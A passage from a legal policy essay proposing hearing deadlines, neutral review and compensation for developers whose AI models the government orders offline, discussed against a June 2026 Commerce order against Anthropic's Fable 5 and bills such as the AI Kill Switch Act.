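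To prevent unnecessary disputes, the six-year limit for suing should also pause during the arbitration, and 28 U.S.C. § 1500 should not apply to a developer that is challenging the order in another court at the same time. Congress would have to write both exceptions into the statute, because judges cannot waive either rule.

### The draft and the June 2026 shutdown

If these rules had applied when Anthropic received Lutnick's letter on the evening of Friday 12 June, the company would still have had to take Fable 5 offline that night, provided officials had a sound basis for fearing an attack. By Saturday evening it would have had the unclassified findings, and it could have asked for a review by Monday. The reviewer would have had to rule by Saturday 20 June, ten days before Commerce lifted the controls.

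Anthropic might have lost that first ruling. Its tests of weaker models helped its case, but a cautious reviewer could have kept Fable offline until the new filter was ready. But Anthropic would have known what the filter had to achieve and when officials had to finish testing it. For the hypothetical model that earns $10 million a day, an eight-day suspension would cost $80 million and an 18-day suspension would cost $180 million.

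The draft gives officials less freedom than they had in June. For instance, if a foreign government were about to use a model in an attack, officials might not want to explain the danger to anyone outside a small intelligence team. They could still act immediately, but they would have to show the reviewer the evidence a few days later.

### Proposals from industry, scholars and Congress

Dario Amodei proposed something similar days before his company received the letter. According to Rozenshtein, he wrote that the government should be able to block deployment of a model that "third-party assessment" showed to be unacceptably risky, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Rozenshtein thinks Congress should set standards and a defined process if the government intends to switch models on and off.

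Amodei's proposal suits decisions about releasing a finished model, because an outside assessor can test the model before the public can use it. In an emergency, the government may have to halt a system before it can be assessed. The choice of assessor also matters, because a developer that hires its own may get a lenient one, while an administration could choose one hostile to a company it dislikes.

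In the R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks*, Adam Thierer objects to "politically unfavored actors" having to withdraw models late on a Friday afternoon to satisfy people in an administration. Written findings and a neutral review would make such an order easier to overturn, but they could not prevent damage in the first few days.

Mark and Scher think their broader scheme for licensing models would need a new statute, since no existing agency has clear authority to run it. They reject the Defense Production Act, which lets the President direct supplies towards national defence, because it is meant to secure access to materials and technology rather than restrict it.

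They also worry that ordinary rulemaking would take too long. The White House's budget office can spend up to 90 days reviewing a proposed rule and another 90 reviewing the final version, with a public comment period of at least 30 to 60 days in between. Collecting information from ten or more companies requires a further approval, which they say can take up to 208 days, though the steps they list add up to 268 days when the budget office's last review is included. They want Congress to exempt AI licensing from these procedures.

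An emergency order against one company would not normally require notice-and-comment rulemaking, but the tests that decide when a model is dangerous probably would. Exempting those tests entirely would remove a useful check, since outside researchers might notice that a test was easy to cheat or measured the wrong thing. Congress could let the agency adopt a test immediately and require it to consider public comments within 60 days.

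Pesticide regulation also shows how licensing can fail after the first approval. In 1972 Congress told the EPA to re-examine tens of thousands of existing products by 1976. The agency found that many old safety studies were missing or unreliable, while the standards for new studies kept rising. Ferguson and Gray explain that even recently approved products could soon have gaps in their data. Congress was still trying to speed up the work in 1988. AI tests change much faster, so an agency that had to relicense every model each time the tests changed could quickly fall behind.

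Mark and Scher consider due process a minor problem for licensing, as long as the law makes clear when a developer gains a right to its licence. That seems right for a company waiting for its first approval. Once a model has millions of users, its developer has much more to lose, so a licensing statute should include an emergency procedure like the one above.

Congress has not yet combined these elements in one law. The AI Kill Switch Act gives officials explicit shutdown powers and protects model weights from deletion. But its triggers include death or large financial damage that has already occurred, so it might not cover a jailbreak that nobody has exploited. It sends challenges straight to the D.C. Circuit, which took four weeks to rule on Anthropic's emergency motion in the Pentagon case. Adding a neutral review within eight days and a way to claim payment would make the bill fairer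 and easier to defend.

The proposed ban on superintelligence would be a general law, so it would not require individual hearings. But a developer should get a hearing if officials claimed that its model was superintelligent, especially if they wanted to destroy it.

The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would create a general federal framework for AI. *The Off Switch*, an article from the law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka, says the draft would also override state laws on model development for three years. If that removed the states' powers to halt a model, the quality of the federal procedure would matter even more.

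The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January, would strengthen the legal basis for an order like the one in June by giving Commerce clear power over remote access. That power alone would not give developers a deadline for a hearing or restore the ordinary court review that export-control law excludes, so Congress would need to add both.
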